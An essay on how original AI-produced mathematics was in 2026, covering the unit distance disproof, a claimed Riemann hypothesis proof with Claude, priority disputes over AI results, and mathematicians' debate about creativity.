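ChatGPT improved a result by the number theorist Mel Nathanson by replacing one ingredient of his method with a more efficient one that specialists already knew. Nathanson studied how many different totals can be made by adding h numbers from a set of k whole numbers, with repeats allowed. With h = 2, the set {0, 1, 2} gives five totals and {0, 1, 4} gives six. He wanted to know how large the numbers must be for such sets to produce every possible count. For h = 2, his method used numbers up to 2^k − 1. In 17 minutes, ChatGPT reduced this limit to a constant times k², which is the best possible apart from the constant.

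For larger h, the best earlier result came from Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT. The numbers in his result grew exponentially with k. ChatGPT's first improvement slowed this to exponential growth in roughly the square root of k. Rajagopal called the improvement a routine modification of his work.

The next step impressed him much more. One component of his construction was a set like

0, 1, 4, 16, 64, …

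Here four copies of one number add up to the next, as in 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. Each such coincidence removes one total, so he could control the count by controlling the coincidences. But every number is four times the one before, so the numbers soon become enormous.

ChatGPT's construction breaks the chain into separate pairs. It starts with numbers u₁, u₂, …, uᵣ that produce no accidental coincidences in short sums, then adds four times each of them:

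0, u₁, u₂, …, uᵣ, 4u₁, 4u₂, …, 4uᵣ.

A set of 21 numbers built Rajagopal's way has 19 of these coincidences, and one built ChatGPT's way has 10. About half as many coincidences are enough. Mathematicians have known since at least 1963 how to choose the starting numbers so that they grow only as a power of r, and the whole construction then grows as a power of k. The final bound is about k^(10h³), while the true answer is at least about k^h. For h = 4, the true answer is therefore between about k^4 and k^640.

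Rajagopal wrote that he would have been very proud to have this idea after a week or two of thinking, and that as far as he could tell it was "completely original". He is a good judge, since he had written the paper that ChatGPT was improving and had just called its previous step routine. The ingredients were all old, but the idea of using them for this purpose was new. Rajagopal had also asked, through Gowers, whether smaller numbers could imitate his sets. He had no idea whether they could, but the question showed which component to replace. Gowers rated the result as a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis that relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas.

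### The unit distance problem

Twelve days after Gowers's post, OpenAI announced a much bigger result. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The combinatorialist Noga Alon believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about this problem.

Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If you shrink the grid until √65 becomes one unit, each of these points has 16 partners. Using 65 × 17 instead doubles the number of partners to 32. Every further prime of the right kind doubles it again, but the primes get larger, so the grid has to grow too. The number of pairs ends up growing as

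n^(1 + c/log log n),

where c is a constant. As n increases, the exponent sinks slowly back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this weakness. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number.

The model changed the number system behind the grid. You can write the point (a, b) as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and in this system some primes break into factors that they don't have among ordinary whole numbers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The partners come from these factors. Larger systems, called number fields, contain other roots, such as √5, and in them a single prime can break into many more factors. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, whereas Erdős had used larger and larger primes in a single system.

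Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. Let f measure the size of the number system. In their version, the prime 101 breaks into f pairs of factors, and the construction has at most A^f points and at least about B^f pairs at unit distance, where A and B don't depend on f. Since

B^f = (A^f)^(log B ÷ log A),

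the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount as long as B is greater than A. The difficulty is to keep it greater, because the whole numbers of a larger system usually spread out so fast that they wipe out the gain. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich constructed endless sequences of number systems in which this doesn't happen. The points start out in a space with many dimensions, and the last step is to keep only one complex coordinate, which places them in a plane. The model used a type of number system in which a number of length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so the unit distances survive.

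In the simplified version, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6×10^-38. The extra factor reaches 2 only when n has roughly 5×10^36 digits, so nobody will ever draw an arrangement that shows the advantage. But the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, so any fixed excess disproves it.

OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose one, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation.

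### How original the disproof was

In the companion paper, Alon and colleagues trace nearly every ingredient to earlier work. Even the use of infinite sequences of number systems had precedents in coding theory and sphere packing. The idea is natural there because those problems involve many dimensions from the start, but applying it to points on a flat plane was new.

Experts also had a reason for not trying it. Will Sawin points out that if you pick any one of the larger number systems and keep adding points, you get Erdős's old bound back, with no hint that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems that varied but stayed below a fixed size. He thought of letting the size increase, but found the prospect frightening because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

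They disagreed about how much credit this step deserves. Arul Shankar took it as proof that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, considered the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's own, and noted that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that she and her co-authors would have found a counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a reason to do that until the model had apparently found one. Her claim is plausible, but knowing that a counterexample exists makes it a good deal easier to find one.

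Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. A solver without hints can try every possible series, so one of k bits takes about 2^k attempts. Ten bits takes about 1,000 attempts, which is easy for a fast machine, while 40 bits takes about a trillion. The first hint for the new proof would be "look for a counterexample", which is only one bit but valuable because nearly everyone believed Erdős. Gowers guesses that the complete series is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a closely related problem, which brought in several surprising ideas. He would still have recommended the new proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation if a person had written it.

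His measure clarifies the disagreement, because an idea can be new to everyone and still be a short step from what experts already know. Shankar was impressed by the step the model took, while Bloom and Wood were thinking about how close it was to existing knowledge.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 of 4,000 open problems, or about 9%. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the average solution took as much computing as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. OpenAI released machine-checkable proofs for 127 of the problems and the agents' reasoning for ten. It didn't say which problems the agents failed to solve.

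A success rate of 9% on problems that nobody had solved is high. It isn't a direct measure of originality, though, because many open problems have attracted little effort. Tao has pointed out that Erdős's problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that often no one had seriously tried the ones that AI solved. The most famous results of 2026 don't have that weakness:

| Result | What AI systems proved, alone or with people | Kind of result |
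|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem, May | Some sets of points have far more unit distances than Erdős expected | Counterexample |
| Cycle double cover conjecture, July | In any network that no single cut link would split, some set of loops uses every link exactly twice | General proof |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September | A fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed | Example |
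| Matrix multiplication, October and November | The best possible method takes about n^(9/4) steps for n-by-n tables of numbers | New method, and a proof that none is faster |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | A 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers is true | General proof |

In August 2026, Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the most famous AI results until then were nearly all examples or counterexamples. He thought this was probably because models know a lot of mathematics and can make many failed attempts, rather than because they have a special talent for such problems. They would then do well whenever the best approach is to try many fairly ordinary ideas until one works. On this view, people are still better at finding surprising, conceptual arguments. Experts' reactions seemed to support him. They were amazed at first, but realised on closer inspection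 that a suitable expert with one small hint could have found the same approach.

Gowers expected his observations to go out of date quickly, and the part about examples largely has. For decades researchers had worked to reduce the number of steps in matrix multiplication, and many expected the exponent to fall to 2. According to Andreas Maier's account from November 2026, OpenAI published a faster method in October and then proved that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. The proof had to rule out every possible method, which can't be done by trying many of them. But trying many lines of argument can still lead to a general proof, so Gowers's explanation may still be right even though the pattern he noticed no longer holds.

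The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's result in the millions of dollars, with about 10,000 agents at work. They took 88 hours, and

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 hours,

or about a hundred years of work without a break. That much effort is compatible with either having a deep idea or trying a great many shallow ones.

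### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a certain function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

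In March Tao had said that mathematicians prize this problem because they were fairly sure that solving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. In October he still thought it needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050 as a possible date. If he was right in March about what a proof would require, this proof contains a new idea, but we still need to find out what the idea is and who had it.

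thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account at length. Alpöge had the plan of combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he picked the right place to try them. Claude then "far outpaced" him.

He gives one example for specialists. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, counts points by constructing a polynomial that equals zero several times over at each of them. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero that counts 20 times at every point, there can be at most

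1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 points.

Detecting these repeated zeros requires differentiation, but you can't differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts as a substitute. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift takes the place of one repetition. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge predicted that this line alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

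This looks like the best candidate so far for a deep new idea from a language model. However, Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admits he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. The computer check shows that the proof is correct but not which parts are new. According to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

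The proof also had predecessors. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a weaker version of the hypothesis, and Alpöge's own timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement from the same day. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told the Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*) that the full proof was still "a very big leap forward" from there.

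Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, may also have been close to a proof. After nearly 12 years of work, he released an unfinished proof of about 900 pages on the same day as Alpöge. His former adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

### Who had the idea first

An AI system that has been exposed to someone's unpublished work can produce a result that looks new to everyone except that person. Two disputes in the autumn of 2026 were about this possibility.

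Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent months using AI to work with Alpöge on the Navier–Stokes problem and related equations. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), he accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem after word of their research spread, and of copying their unusual approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work and said the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool could not have influenced the model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force.

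OpenAI says the effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million reward each, had been solved. Such a rumour is a hint in Gowers's sense, because it suggests that current AI can solve these problems and that spending millions of dollars on them may be worthwhile, without revealing the method. If OpenAI is right, its model found the method by itself after a small hint about where to look, whereas if Buckmaster is right, the model carried out somebody else's idea extremely fast. The proof can't settle this, because it would be equally valid either way.

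The other dispute is about biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but he thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic says that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

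If the Copenhagen team found the system first, the idea wasn't historically new when Claude had it. Claude could still have found it independently, since people often reach the same result separately, as Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did with calculus. Both disputes are weak evidence of copying, because neither accuser has shown how the information reached the model. Still, the disputes mean that neither result is a clean test of whether AI can have an important idea unaided. The unit distance disproof is a better test, because nobody has claimed to have found it first.

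### Old techniques and new concepts

In May 2026, Castelvecchi wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were still mostly "rehashing techniques" from the literature. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divides AI's advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. In Boden's terms, these advances show the combining and exploring kinds of creativity, and sceptics find the transforming kind missing.

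Both cases above fit this description. ChatGPT combined Rajagopal's framework with sets that others had constructed decades earlier, and OpenAI's model combined Erdős's grid with Golod and Shafarevich's number systems. Neither introduced a concept that needed a new name. The chain of theta lifts might turn out to be one, but it also derives from Stepanov's argument.

The distinction is hard to apply, though. Gowers says that a lot of good human mathematics consists of combining existing knowledge and techniques. Guth and Katz's proof, his example of a deeper proof, also looks more like a set of surprising connections than a new concept. In his account, the difference between it and the unit distance disproof is the number of hints an expert would need to find each, which is a matter of degree.

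### Solving problems and choosing them

People chose the problem in each of these cases. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, says mathematical creativity lies mainly in finding the big question and the direction from which to approach it. His colleague Lauren Williams divides research into finding the question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller questions, and solving those. First Proof tested only the last part because it is the easiest to measure.

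By November AI had done much more than solve small questions. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture had to find its own framework, which is the second of Williams's parts. Claude also did some of this for the Riemann hypothesis, within the plan Alpöge had chosen. There is much less evidence about the first part. Daniel Litt, who also co-wrote the companion paper, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a person picks a few questions out of curiosity. Gowers expects AI to soon become good at building theories and asking interesting questions, but calls this a guess.

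On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao and Hairer, published an open letter about AI companies' race to solve famous problems. They called the goals of the companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned", because solving problems is only a means to understanding. Infobae's *Matemáticos destacados firman carta que acusa a las empresas de IA* (2026) reports that they also criticized companies for rushing to announce solutions without isolating new methods or citing earlier work. More than 8,000 colleagues later signed the letter.

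This complaint bears on whether AI has new ideas, because someone has to separate a proof's method from the rest of the proof before anyone can compare that method with earlier work. Nine experts did this for the unit distance problem, but nobody has yet done it for most of the 372 problems in October.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agreed with much of the letter but not with its ranking of understanding above solutions. He argues that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others do the reverse, and that neither approach is wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind expects the letter to seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages that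 no individual can fully understand. Mathematicians accepted it anyway and spent years making sense of it.

### Why mathematics came first

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a finished proof, which helps train a model and pick out its best attempts. Few other subjects allow this kind of checking. A database search can show that an enzyme system exists, but finding out what it does takes laboratory work, and as of early October nobody knew the function of the one Claude found. Experts in the research-proposal experiments likewise thought less of the AI ideas once somebody had carried them out.

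AI may have produced new ideas outside pure mathematics. The Decoder mentions a physicist's December 2025 paper whose central idea came from GPT-5. One paper is weak evidence, and because it was chosen after the fact, we don't know how many useless ideas GPT-5 had given other physicists. Wood makes the same point about mathematics, where outsiders see the successes but not the cases where a model's claimed proof was wrong.

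Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond mathematics and programming. Alternatively, models may have equally good ideas in other subjects, but nobody can easily pick them out. In that case, better experiments and faster laboratories would help a lot, whereas they would hardly help if models don't have such ideas.

### Human discoveries under the same tests

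Requiring new ideas to have new ingredients would rule out much of the best human work. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize problem solved before 2026, by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had started about twenty years earlier. Henri Poincaré had posed the question in 1904. Completing the programme still required several new ideas that Hamilton and everyone else had missed.

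People also judge AI more strictly than humans on whether its ideas came from earlier work. Wood notes that if a person had published the unit distance argument without citing the closely related work, readers would have assumed that the person didn't know about it and had come up with the ideas independently. A language model doesn't get the same benefit of the doubt, because it has in some sense read all of that work. This is reasonable, but it lets experts describe almost any AI result as derivative if they search hard enough. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to look at a finished proof and call it obvious.

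AI clearly hasn't yet produced anything comparable to the idea of a group in mathematics, and very few people have. Évariste Galois developed that idea while studying which equations have a formula for their solutions, and mathematicians now use it in nearly every part of their subject. Hairer, who now also advises OpenAI on releasing its mathematical results, said in October that a problem's importance eventually depends on the new avenues it opens and what its proof reveals about other problems. That can take decades to become clear. Galois died in 1832, and his main work on groups didn't appear in print until 1846.
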